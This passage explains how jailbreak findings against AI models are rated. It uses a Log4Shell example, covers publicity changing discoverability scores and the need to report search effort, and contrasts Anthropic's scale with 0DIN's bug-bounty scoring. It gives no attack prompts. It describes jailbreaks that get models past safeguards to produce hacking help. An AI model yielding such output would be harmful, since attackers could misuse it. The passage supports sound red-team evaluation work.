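However, severity levels from different dates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same behaviour today would rate level 0, because every scanner can detect the flaw. If testers rated an old model's jailbreaks in 2024 and a new model's in 2026, the new model might look safer only because public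 tools had improved. To compare the models fairly, testers would have to rate both sets of jailbreaks against the tools available on the same date.

Publicity can also change a jailbreak's level. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret can score zero for discoverability, then get the full score once it is public. This helps in deciding how urgently to respond, but publication doesn't make the model any weaker. For comparisons between generations, it would be better to publish the four scores separately and leave discoverability out, or to assume that attackers know about both jailbreaks.

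A severity rating also doesn't replace a success rate or a measure of effort, because it describes a jailbreak that somebody has found, not how hard it would be to find another. Finding no critical jailbreaks in ten hours is much weaker evidence than finding none in a thousand, so testers would still need to report how long they searched.

Different scales can also rank the same jailbreak differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a bug-bounty programme's score from 0 to 10, which depends on how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on, and how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak that works on only one company's newest model would lose points for its narrow reach. Anthropic's scale measures breadth across hacking tasks instead of vendors, so the same jailbreak could still be critical.
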